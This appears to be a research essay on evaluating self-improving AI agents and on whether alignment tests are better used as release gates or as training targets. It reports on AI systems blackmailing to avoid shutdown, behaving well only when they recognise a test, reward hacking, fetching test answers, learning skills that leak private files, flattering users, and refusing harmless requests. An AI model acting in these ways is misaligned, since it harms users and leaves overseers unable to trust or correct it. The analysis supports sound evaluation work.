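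These figures imply that models passed many broken tasks. A score of 80.3% is about 587 tasks, but the agents' review flagged all but 531 as broken, so the best model must have passed at least 56 flagged tasks. About 30 of the flagged tasks were easy to pass because their tests were too weak to catch an incomplete fix. The other 26 or more passes must come from good guesses, memory or mistakes in the audit. The first audit was unlikely to find weak tests because it covered only tasks that a model often failed.

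The remedy is to repair or remove the faulty tasks and publish what changed. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should come with audit results, checks for leaks, a list of the hidden requirements in its tests, and a second score on any cleaner subset. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic's headline scores already exclude tasks that show signs of memorisation. A team that cleans up a gate set should decide which tasks to drop before it sees which version benefits.

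### When the incumbent solves 38 of 40

Even a perfect set of private tasks stops being useful for deciding promotions when the incumbent solves nearly all of it. If the incumbent solves 38 of 40 tasks, a candidate can beat it on at most two. Two wins and no losses give $p = 1/2^2 = 0.25$ in the paired test, so even a candidate that solves all 40 can't pass at the 5% level. Passing requires at least five wins, so a 40-task gate can't confirm any improvement once the incumbent solves 36.

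A larger set raises this limit, but detecting gains that matter still takes many tasks. Going from 95% to 97.5% halves the number of failures, which users would surely notice. If the candidate achieves this gain by winning 3% of tasks and losing 0.5%, an 80% chance of detecting it requires about 340 tasks. Harder tasks are usually a better remedy.

The old set can still detect damage, because a candidate could fail some of the 38 tasks that the incumbent passes. An edit that breaks a tenth of all such tasks has a 98% chance of breaking at least one of these. Programmers keep *regression suites* for this purpose, which are collections of tests that a program already passes and that they rerun after every change. If an old gate set were used this way, the gate would check only for losses instead of wins. It would rerun each task that the incumbent passed and the candidate failed a few times,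 and reject the candidate if the failure persisted.

A clean result doesn't prove that an edit is harmless. An edit that causes no losses on 38 tasks could still break as many as 7.6% of all such tasks, at 95% confidence. Leaked tasks also make poor regression tests, since the agent may remember the answer even after an edit has damaged its ability to work it out.

### How common saturation is

Researchers call a benchmark *saturated* when it can no longer separate the best systems. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 language-model benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. They compare the best score, $s_1$, with the fifth best, $s_5$, and calculate

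$$S = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}\right)^2\right)$$

where SE is the standard error of the difference. The index approaches 1 as the gap becomes small compared with the noise, and they call a value of 0.7 or more high.

The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the noise. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, they treat a benchmark with $n$ questions as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$. For 500 questions and scores of 80% and 75%, this gives an index of 0.85, which counts as highly saturated. With the real number of questions, the index would be 0.03. When they used the real number for all 60 benchmarks, only 18.3% stayed in the same category out of five, although the ranking was similar. The study is therefore better evidence for how benchmarks rank by saturation than for how many are saturated.

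The formula also doesn't depend on how high the scores are. A benchmark on which five models are stuck at 30% would count as saturated, though Akhtar and colleagues call this *stagnation* in their discussion. A gate that uses such a benchmark still has plenty of unsolved tasks that a better candidate could solve, so its designer should count them before replacing the set.

Of the benchmarks over five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those under two years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. Private benchmarks were no less likely to be saturated than public ones, though this is weak evidence because only four were private. Keeping a benchmark private can't stop models from reaching the maximum score by getting better at the task, and saturation for that reason is good news.

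### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

A set that looks exhausted on one measure may still separate systems on another. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to answer correctly every time, across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8%. Their scores then ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, a spread of about 12 points instead of about two.

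These figures show that a high average can hide unreliable performance. They don't measure how often models fail ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one model had already got wrong.

A gate could use the same idea by running each of its 40 tasks four times and counting a task as solved only if every attempt succeeds. This helps only if the incumbent solves some tasks inconsistently. If it has a 95% chance of solving any task on each attempt, it will pass about 33 of them, which leaves room for about seven wins. But if it always solves 38 tasks and never solves the other two, its score stays at 38.

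### Work the set never sampled

Suppose the 40 spreadsheet tasks came from a help forum where people mostly asked about single formulas. Two years later, accountants are giving the agent whole workbooks to reconcile. The team wouldn't see this change in the gate's scores. They would have to compare the benchmark's tasks with a sample of recent requests.

Newer coding benchmarks respond to a change of this kind. *SWE Atlas* includes tasks such as writing tests and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* uses short, natural requests, and bug reports that require the agent to investigate a running program. It contrasts its requests with a SWE-Bench Pro instruction that is about 6,000 characters long and contains some 39 names from the code. *Senior SWE-Bench* also scores code quality, since a fix can pass every test and still be hard to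 maintain.

The new benchmarks provide good evidence that the old ones leave out work people now give to agents, but they don't show how much this omission matters for a gate. An edit that helps with detailed bug reports may help just as much with vague ones, and the only way to find out is to test it on both.

### Linking old and new sets

New tasks can fix leaks, ceilings and outdated samples, but their scores can't be compared directly with past ones. If an agent scored 95% on the old set and scores 60% on the new one, the new tasks may be harder, or the agent may have got worse. A promotion decision doesn't need the old score, because the gate can run both versions of the agent on the new tasks. Measuring progress over several years does require comparable scores.

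Exam boards face the same problem, made harder because different students sit each exam. *A Comparison of Four Linear Equating Methods for the Common-Item Nonequivalent Groups* describes the usual solution, which is to include some of the same questions, called *anchor items*, in both exams. The two groups' results on the shared questions show how much stronger one group is. Any further difference in their total scores reflects the difficulty of the exams.

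This works less well for a small gate. *The biggest equating study in the world ever*, which used data from 1,000 real exams, tested overlaps of 18% to 40%. A 40-task gate with those overlaps would have seven to 16 shared tasks, and a pass rate measured on ten tasks has a standard error of about 15 points. The shared tasks are also the oldest, so they are the most likely to have leaked. If a new model has memorised their answers, the link will overstate its progress and make the new tasks look harder than they are.

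AI systems allow a better link between the old and new sets, because a saved version can take both in full without learning from the first. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) puts different sets of questions on one scale by testing the same models on each. If an early version of the agent scores 70% on the old set and 46% on the new one, and a later version scores 80% on the new set, adding the 24-point difference would give the later version an impossible 104% on the old set. A common alternative is to use log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The early version's log-odds are 1.01 higher on the old set than on the new one, and adding 1.01 to the later version's log-odds gives the equivalent of 92% on the old set.

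The calculation assumes that the new set is harder by the same amount for every system. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) warns that log-odds are a natural choice but not the only correct one, and that a link can fail when a new benchmark requires different skills. It estimates that detecting a 10% departure from the assumed link takes about 23 to 31 systems tested on both sets. It had six such systems for MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro.

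Few teams keep that many versions of an agent, but running even two or three on both sets gives a rough link between the scores and may show that the sets rank the versions differently. Teams have to do this while the old versions still run, and an agent built on a commercial model stops running when the provider withdraws that model.

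## Should alignment tests be gates or training targets?

An alignment test that no longer works could lead a company to release a dangerous model, which is worse than the wasted effort a failed coding benchmark can cause. A model is *aligned* if it pursues what its developers intended, even when nobody is checking. To find signs of misalignment, a typical test puts the model in an invented situation where lying or sabotage would help it reach a goal, then records what it does.

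If a model fails an alignment test, its developers can use the test as a gate by discarding the model and training another one differently. They can also use it as a training target by rewarding the model for passing and training it until it does. The choice matters more for alignment than for spreadsheets, because a misaligned model may learn to behave well only in situations that resemble the test.

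### Discarding the models that fail

Suppose a company has 100 ideas for training an aligned model, and ten of them would work. Its alignment test is right 90% of the time, so nine of the ten aligned models would pass and so would nine of the 90 misaligned ones. A model that passes then has a 50% chance of being aligned, compared with 10% for an untested model. In general, a pass multiplies the odds that a model is aligned:

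$$\text{odds}(\text{aligned} \mid \text{pass}) = \text{odds}(\text{aligned}) \times \frac{\Pr(\text{pass} \mid \text{aligned})}{\Pr(\text{pass} \mid \text{misaligned})}$$

Here the odds start at 1 to 9, and the test multiplies them by nine.

Now suppose the company penalises the model during training for failing the test. A misaligned model may need only a small change to pass, such as learning never to blackmail anyone in a story about an AI that faces shutdown. Training could easily make that small change without the larger one needed to align the model. In the worst case, every model passes and the chance that a given model is aligned is still 10%.

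A gate therefore preserves information that training on the test can destroy, but it can't make up for a weak test or poor ideas. If only 1% of ideas work and an aligned model is twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. A gate is also expensive. In the first example, 18% of models pass, so the company would need to train between five and six models on average to get one that passes.

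The calculation assumes that the ideas succeed or fail independently, which is optimistic, because ideas from the same researchers tend to share assumptions. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is fairly easy and 20% of the ideas work, and a 50% chance that it is hard and none of them do. The average is still 10%. But a company that keeps training models until one passes will eventually get a pass even if none of its ideas work. The model that passes has about a 35% chance of being aligned. This falls to 21% if the first pass comes on the tenth attempt, because a long run of failures is evidence against all the ideas, including the one that finally passed.

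### Repairing the models that fail

Companies are unlikely to discard an expensive model because it fails an alignment test. More often, engineers will study the failure, add training data or change a reward, and test the model again. Each repair depends on earlier results from the same test, so the engineers are reusing the test adaptively and, in effect, optimising the model to pass it. After enough repairs, the gate has become a training target, even if no training run used its score as a reward.

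In the example, 82 of the 100 models fail at first, and 81 of those are misaligned. Suppose the engineers repair all 82 until they pass, and a share $f$ of the repairs to misaligned models really aligns them. The number of aligned models is then $10 + 81f$. If every repair is superficial, only 10 of the 100 models are aligned, the same as with no test. Discarding the failed models would leave a group that is 50% aligned, and to match that, about half of the repairs to misaligned models must really align them.

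This is also the main argument for training on alignment tests. Training on a test may weaken it as evidence, but can still be worthwhile if it makes enough models aligned. If training makes the test in the example useless, it has to raise the share of aligned models from 10% to above 50% to beat the gate. That might be possible early in training, when a model can't yet fake good behaviour, if the values it learns then are hard to dislodge later. A company that can afford only one full training run has another reason to train on the test, because it can't discard a model that fails and train a new one.

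As a compromise, a company can use the test on small, cheap training runs to learn which ideas produce aligned models, then use the best idea in the expensive run without training on the test. This only works if the ideas that work best on small models also work on large ones.

How many repairs are real is an empirical question, and the answer seems to depend heavily on what the repair teaches.

### Training on the blackmail scenarios

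In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, including blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how the company then tried to correct this in its own models. The main measure was how often a model took the harmful option in scenarios involving blackmail, research sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

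As an obvious first fix, the researchers generated thousands of similar scenarios, kept the responses in which the assistant behaved well, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. In a second version, they added instructions during generation so that the assistant discussed its ethical reasons for refusing. In a third, quite different dataset, the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice.

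| Extra training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Models trained on the last two datasets do equally well on this test, but a broader automated assessment found differences between them. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misalignment on held-out audits, while the model trained on advice did best in the overall category for misaligned behaviour. They call training on scenarios like the test risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

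In terms of the earlier calculation, repairs that taught reasons were real more often than repairs that imitated the test, which were mostly superficial. The quality of the reasons also mattered. Claude rewrote each response in the advice data to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate of harmful choices rose to 19%, almost as high as with no extra training.

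In another experiment, training on a large set of documents about the constitution and fictional stories of AIs behaving well also reduced the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In a series of runs on a smaller model, the benefit of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards.

The researchers compared many versions of their datasets on the three scenarios, so they used those scenarios as a gate many times. The low rates of harmful choices are therefore probably somewhat optimistic, and the broader assessment is better evidence. The researchers also compared released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on synthetic scenarios like these, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.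 This fits the same explanation, but the two models differ in many other ways.

### Good behaviour in chat, bad behaviour with tools

The original failures had a related cause. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of its training against harmful behaviour consisted of conversations without tool use. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that this had been enough when models were used mostly for chat, but left a gap once they were used as agents. An alignment gate made up of such conversations would have had the same gap, however many it included.

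A small change to the training helped close the gap. The researchers kept the users' harmful requests but added descriptions of tools, which the model never needed, and more varied background instructions. The model then improved faster on the dilemmas, even though the exercises were still conversations. This suggests that variety in training can carry over to agentic work, although the effect was small.

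A model's good behaviour in training does not show how it will behave elsewhere. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the principles they should follow, then gave them ordinary alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on the principles in the earlier documents. A gate that tested only situations from the alignment training might well pass both models.

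New kinds of failure also keep appearing after developers have dealt with the old ones. A year after the blackmail results, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described frontier models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers. A model that had learned only to refuse blackmail could still fail in any of these ways.

### AI agents that optimised ten alignment tests

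If training on one test produces narrow repairs, training on several different tests at once might do better. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried this with AI agents as the researchers. The ten failures studied included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the truth) and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, trying them on a small open model and sharing the results.

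The study divided its tests into the same three roles as a well-designed skill-learning loop:

- Three to five public benchmarks per failure served as the optimisation target. The agents knew their names and saw the model's scores, but never saw the test questions.
- A further benchmark, hidden from the agents, served as the gate. The researchers used it to choose one of the leading methods for further testing.
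- Audits with a tool called Petri served as the sealed test. In each audit, one AI model invented a new scenario and talked with the trained model for up to five turns, and a judge scored the worst behaviour from 1 to 10.

The agents tried to raise a combined score. For each benchmark $b$, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had closed,

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

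and took the geometric mean across the benchmarks. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would get 40% from an ordinary average but zero from a geometric mean. This stopped the agents from neglecting any one benchmark.

The methods generalised fairly well. For all ten failures, the method with the highest combined score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The selected methods improved the Petri results for almost every failure and conversation length, and they still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

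The variety of the benchmarks seems to have been essential. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the web version of the study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe a team that optimised a single benchmark for hidden malicious instructions. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second benchmark for the same failure, and on a third it made the model worse (−11.9%). Three teams that each optimised one benchmark for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) also made good progress on their own benchmark but, on average, almost none on the others.

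Optimising for HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark, also rewarded refusing everything. Methods that failed a separate check for refusing harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap on average, while those that passed closed 28.6%. Without that check, the agents would have chosen models that looked safer but were much less useful.

Even with several benchmarks, higher scores eventually stopped bringing much further improvement in the audits. Chen and colleagues ranked the methods for two failures by their combined benchmark score and audited four from each ranking:

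| Position in the ranking | Deception, audit score | Hidden instructions, audit score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Lowest | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Lower scores are safer. Nearly all the improvement came in the bottom half of the ranking, and for deception the top-ranked method was no safer than one from the middle. We would expect this if the agents had begun to fit features of the benchmarks that have little to do with safety. But there were four methods per failure, and each of the upper deception scores had a margin of about 0.6, so small further gains could have gone unnoticed. If the pattern holds more widely, a team could stop optimising once the score is reasonably good, since going further takes effort and may weaken the benchmark as evidence.

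The check on general ability was also lenient. It rejected a method only if the trained model was clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but all ten passed this check because its samples were too small to confirm a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Passing therefore ruled out only large losses, as with the tolerance rules that let small losses add up.

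The researchers flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the reported results came from flagged methods.

Chen and colleagues then gave Claude Sonnet 5 the harder job of aligning an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Training on about 2,400 examples produced an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. The score came from Petri audits, which had been the sealed test in the main experiment. Here they were the target, and the agent tried more than 50 solutions against them, so the result is weaker evidence that the improvement would carry over to other tests.

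Researchers already knew how to measure all ten failures. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that broader automation of alignment research could convince people that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if the agents doing the research aren't trying to sabotage it. These results don't answer that concern, because nobody can optimise or check a benchmark for a failure nobody has thought of.

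### Gates that left safety out

A model can also pass a gate despite harmful behaviour if none of the tests measures that behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulses. OpenAI reported that its offline tests had looked good and that users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead.

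OpenAI had also used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the rewards in training, so users' approval influenced both the model's behaviour and the decision whether to release it. A trial that measured approval was unlikely to reveal that training had made the model too agreeable. The testers' doubts were more independent evidence, but they had less influence on the decision.

Self-improving agents can make a similar mistake when they treat every completed task as a success. *Practice Makes Unsafe* tested this with 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Harmful and related harmless requests alternated in blocks of three, and the agent could update its skills after each block. It then received three harmless tasks in a new session, with only its skills carried over. In one example, a user asks the agent to make a code project automatically send private settings files to an outside address.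 The agent saves the procedure as the standard setup and later repeats it for someone who asks only for the standard setup.

All 21 combinations of agent and learning method wrote some unsafe skills, and 15 of them caused harm in the new session. One method, SkillsVote, learns only from tasks it counts as successful, and in this experiment it counted completing a harmful request as a success. When Claude Code used SkillsVote, it caused harm in 14 of the 75 final tasks, compared with none when it learned nothing.

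When given harmful requests, the Hermes agent completed the harmful goal 66.2% of the time with SkillOpt, which uses a strict gate, compared with 43.6% without any learning. SkillOpt also raised the rate for two other agents but lowered it for OpenAI's Codex. By the main judge's assessment, SkillOpt caused no harm in the new session with any agent. A gate that rewards harmful success can make an agent more willing to cause harm when asked, but the experiment doesn't show that SkillOpt's gate spreads that harm to later harmless work.

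Methods without such a gate were no safer. AutoSkill, which learns from every task, successful or not, caused harm in 12 of the 75 final tasks with Claude Code. EvoSkill, which learns from failures, caused harm in the most tasks, 23. In this experiment, refusing a harmful request counted as a failure, so EvoSkill could treat the refusal as a problem for a new skill to fix. All of these rules failed to score harm separately from success.

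*Practice Makes Unsafe* also tested a separate safety check called SafeEvolve. One model looks for unsafe instructions in each new skill, another deletes or narrows them, and the system retires skills that later lead to harm. Averaged over two learning methods on one agent, SafeEvolve reduced harm in the new session from 21.3% of tasks to 4.0%, but it also reduced task completion from 53.3% to 40.7%. With a second version that first confirmed that a repaired skill still worked, the agent caused harm in 5.3% of tasks and completed 52.0%.

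A version that used only information about usefulness reduced harm to 8.0% and raised completion to 72.0%, so much of the improvement came from managing the skills better. Also checking for harm still seems worthwhile, since it reduced harm further to 4.0%, but that difference is only six of the 150 tasks.

### Models that recognise the test

These methods all assume that a model behaves the same in tests as in real use. A model that can tell the two apart might behave well only when it suspects a test, and a larger gate set would not help if the model recognised the new tasks as tests too.

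In the example with 100 training ideas, suppose the misaligned models recognise the test half the time and always behave well when they do. Their pass rate rises from 10% to 55%, and the chance that a passing model is aligned falls from 50% to about 15%. If they recognise the test every time, they all pass and the chance falls to about 9%, which is slightly worse than with no test because the test still rejects one of the ten aligned models by mistake.

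A staged test could also make a model look worse than it is. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude read the blackmail scenario as the start of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 made harmful choices more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A failure may therefore partly reflect what the model has learned about fictional AIs rather than how it would act in real work.

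Researchers have tried to limit the problem in several ways. Kutasov and colleagues experimented on models that had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenarios. Those models couldn't have read about the scenarios, but a model may still notice that a story seems staged. When Chen and colleagues used audits as the target, they rejected any training method that made the model more aware of being evaluated. Like any other test, this check could fail under repeated optimisation, if training teaches a model to stop mentioning its suspicions while still acting on them.

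Developers can also miss evidence in their own records. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which a model had broken into real outside systems. It had found them by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. The search missed a set of transcripts, which the company found in August while gathering material for the evaluation group METR. These contained a fourth incident, from January, so the test had brought out the bad behaviour about seven months before anyone noticed it.

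Claude Opus 4.5 never took the harmful option in Kutasov and colleagues' dilemmas, but they acknowledge that Anthropic's audits can't yet rule out situations in which the model would choose to take catastrophic action on its own. They also write that models aren't yet capable enough for a failure such as blackmail to be catastrophic. The same test results will therefore be less reassuring as models become more capable.

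## How can a gate be built to test generalisation?

A gate can test generalisation only if its tasks differ from the ones that shaped the candidate. Tasks from the same pool would keep rewarding habits like the spreadsheet agent's use of fixed values. The designer has to decide how different the gate's tasks should be, and then make sure that candidates can't pass them in unintended ways.

### Four distances from the training tasks

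| Distance | Example for the spreadsheet agent | What a pass shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instances | Other workbooks from the same source, with the same checker | The candidate has not just stored answers | It may depend on a quirk of the source or the checker |
| New task families | Charts and reconciliations, after training on formulas | The change helps with other kinds of work | All the families may share a checker or a style of request |
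| New domains | Court forms or databases, with other software and conventions | The change doesn't depend on one field's conventions | Invented tasks may leave out what users need |
| Real downstream use | An accountant's own workbook, checked again when next month's figures arrive | The result does its job | Results are slow, few and noisy |

*SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that appeared only when the domain changed. The system wrote a skill for filling in forms by training on a medical intake form, and the skill was then tested on a California small-claims court form. An agent passed all four attempts without the skill and failed all five with it. The skill included a rule to leave a field empty if the description didn't mention it. This was right for the medical form, but on the court form the agent has to tick "no" instead. With the skill, the agent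 still passed 43 of the 47 checks, so most of what the system had learned carried over. Adding more medical forms to the gate would not have exposed the bad rule, because the rule works on those forms.

Failures on distant tasks are harder to interpret, because a skill for filling in medical forms can work well on those forms and still be useless for legal work. It makes sense to include tasks at several distances and score each distance separately, since a gain on nearby tasks can hide a loss on distant ones in a combined score.

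### AIDE²: private scores and outside benchmarks

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested AIDE², a self-improving system, at all four distances. In AIDE², an outer agent rewrites the code of an inner research agent, which uses a language model to write and test code. The inner agent receives a task, such as making a model more accurate, and tries many solutions on a fixed budget. It sees a public score for each solution and submits one, which the system scores on private data. The inner agent's grade is its average private score across all tasks. A rewrite replaces the current version if its grade is higher.

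The inner agent never sees the private scores, so it can't tune its solutions to them. Across three runs, about a quarter of the rewrites the system graded and rejected had beaten the incumbent on public scores. A gate that used public scores could have promoted some of these, although some of the disagreement between public and private scores must be due to chance.

The outer agent, however, reads the private grades before it writes each new version, and the tasks stay the same throughout. For the outer agent, the grade is an optimisation target. In the main run, which lasted eight days, the system accepted seven of 99 rewrites and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Srikanth and colleagues don't treat that rise as evidence of generalisation beyond the selection tasks. They tested the agents on four outside benchmarks that had no influence on the run:

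| Outside benchmark | Starting agent | After step 47 | After step 85 | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 ± 33 | 1,713 ± 26 | 1,790 ± 9 | 1,511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (machine learning research) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
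| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The margins are one standard error. Weather forecasting was a new domain, while the other three benchmarks had new tasks from families that the selection tasks also covered. Both evolved agents beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks, which is good evidence that the loop learned something general.

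Between steps 47 and 85, the ALE-Bench score clearly improved, but the other three hardly moved. Some of the increase in the grade over those steps may therefore have been luck or specific to the selection tasks. The final agent's lead over the human-built one is also clear only on ALE-Bench. On FML-Bench the two are practically equal, and the weather result comes from three runs of a single task.

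The final test was close to real downstream use. Each agent tried to speed up GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, and saw only how fast each kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then put the kernels into the code for training three kinds of model. They counted a case as reward hacking if a kernel looked at least slightly faster in isolation but crashed or lost more than half its speedup in training. The reward hacking rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% at step 47 and 32% at step 85, although kernel tasks were not used in selection.

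This result is encouraging but weaker than the percentages suggest. The rates correspond to 21, 15 and 12 of the 38 combinations of kernel and training code. The overall drop is about twice its standard error if the cases are independent, but they may not be, since one kernel can appear in more than one combination. The human-built agent's 39% and the final agent's 32% differ by only three cases. An agent would also have a lower rate if it sped up fewer kernels in isolation, because only kernels sped up in isolation can count towards the rate.

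One promoted change also shows that the gate doesn't stop a candidate from changing how it is scored. A scoring script for one task crashed on every test case whenever a single case failed, and the final agent includes a patch that prevents this. The patch was helpful, but a candidate that can repair its own scoring could also corrupt it. Another of the agent's changes, a penalty meant to avoid lucky high scores, never affected which solution it submitted, so a promoted rewrite can include useless parts along with useful ones.

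Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that noise in the grades could promote a bad rewrite and derail the rest of the search. The outside tests used agents from the run that accepted seven rewrites, while two other runs accepted only two and four. All five researchers work at Weco AI, which also built the human-engineered agent, so an independent replication would be valuable. The starting agent was a pared-down version of an older one, which left room for large gains.

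### Scoring outside the candidate's control

An accident with a research agent shows why candidates shouldn't calculate their own scores. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Its code stored the correct outcomes as words but set the scoring function to look for the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function found no matches, so it returned an error of zero whatever the predictions were. Zero is a perfect score, so the search ranked this ordinary model as the best, and no later model could beat it.

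AIRA2, a research agent developed at Meta, avoids this by scoring every solution in a separate environment. The system sets aside 10% of the labelled data to guide the search and another 10% to choose the final solution. The agents see the score on the search data but never the labels. On 30 machine learning competitions, AIRA2 reached an average percentile of 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72 hours. When agents chose their own data splits and reported their own scores, the figures were 56.8 and 56.3. The differences are 15.0 and 19.7 points, though the paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4.

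The comparison changed both the data splits and the scoring, so it can't show which mattered more. But using the untouched 10% instead of the search data for the final choice made little difference. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier decline came mostly from inconsistent scoring, where a lucky split could make a weak solution look good, rather than from overfitting to the data.

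Separate scoring doesn't help if the answers are available elsewhere. On another benchmark, AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11 of 20 tasks, but a manual audit found problems with five of them. On a set of finance questions, the agent downloaded the original dataset, built a table of the test answers and scored 100%. A gate therefore also needs limits on internet access, or tasks whose answers nobody has published.

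### Checking the edit for leaks

A gate can check the edit itself for some problems before running any tasks. In *HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), a separate language model compares each proposed edit with the failed training tasks. It scores each edited file from 0 to 1 for how directly the file contains the tasks' questions and answers, and rejects the edit if any score exceeds 0.8. It also rejects an edit that adds more than five worked examples to a file. After a rejection, the optimiser receives the reason and may revise the edit up to three times.

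To be accepted, an edit must score at least as well as the incumbent on the current batch of 40 training tasks. It may lose at most 2.5 points, or one task, on each of the two previous batches. Held-out tasks are used only at the end of each pass through the training data, to choose among the accepted versions.

Accuracy on a set of questions about telephone networks fell from 86.9% to 80.1% without the leak and example checks. This is some evidence that the checks help, but it comes from one in-house dataset, and Jiang and colleagues removed both checks together. Other parts of the system contributed more, and accuracy fell to 57.8% when the optimiser could no longer compare failed attempts with successful ones.

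SkillEvolver has a longer list of nine checks. A new agent session acts as the auditor and carries them out without seeing the validation tasks. It looks for file names and values copied from the training task, scripts that assume a fixed column position, and thresholds that the agent should work out each time. It also checks whether agents run the skill's main script at all, since a skill that agents ignore can appear harmless. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the effect of each check separately.

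The audit can miss leaks too. One SkillEvolver skill contained the right procedure for planning household chores, but agents never loaded it. The revised description named the benchmark task and a particular error message. Agents then loaded the skill in all five attempts, and the score rose from 0 to 1. Someone with the same planning problem outside the benchmark might never use those words. The medical-form rule also passed the audit, because it copied nothing from the training form and agreed with all the available evidence. Leak checks are easy to run and catch crude copying, but finding a rule that is too narrow requires testing it on different tasks.

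### Changed context, tempting shortcuts and combined skills

A new task can resemble the old one so closely that the agent hardly has to adapt. Lei, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *SkillEvolBench*, designed 180 tasks that change specific features instead. They wrote 30 families of six tasks, covering work such as repairing code, transforming documents and scheduling meetings. The agent learns from three tasks in each family and may update its skills after them. The researchers then freeze the skills and test the agent on the other three:

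- One places the same need inside a broader request, so the agent has to recognise that the skill applies.
- One offers a shortcut that would satisfy a superficial check.
- One requires the skill to work together with others.

Hidden tests cover unusual cases, and further checks look at how the agent worked, for example whether it hard-coded a value or skipped validation.

When agents wrote skills from experience and revised them after failures, their success on a repeat of the learning tasks was on average 4.0 points higher than without skills, but their success on new tasks was 2.6 points lower. Eight of the study's ten model configurations did worse on the new tasks, and the largest average loss, 5.3 points, was on the tasks with tempting shortcuts. A gate that repeated the learning tasks would have favoured many of these skill collections.

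Each of the three new roles has only 30 tasks, so the figures for single models are too noisy to rank them. The average is more informative, though all ten configurations faced the same tasks. When Lei and colleagues gave agents summaries of their earlier attempts instead of skills, the average success rate on the new tasks was 37.6%, compared with 34.7% with no memory. So the experience was useful, but the agents seem to have lost something when they condensed it into general instructions.

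A gate could adopt this structure with little extra work by adding to each task family one version with a changed context and one with a shortcut. Combined tasks serve the same purpose as the joint checks on interacting skills, but they test the skills together on work that requires the combination.

### Rotating and generated tasks

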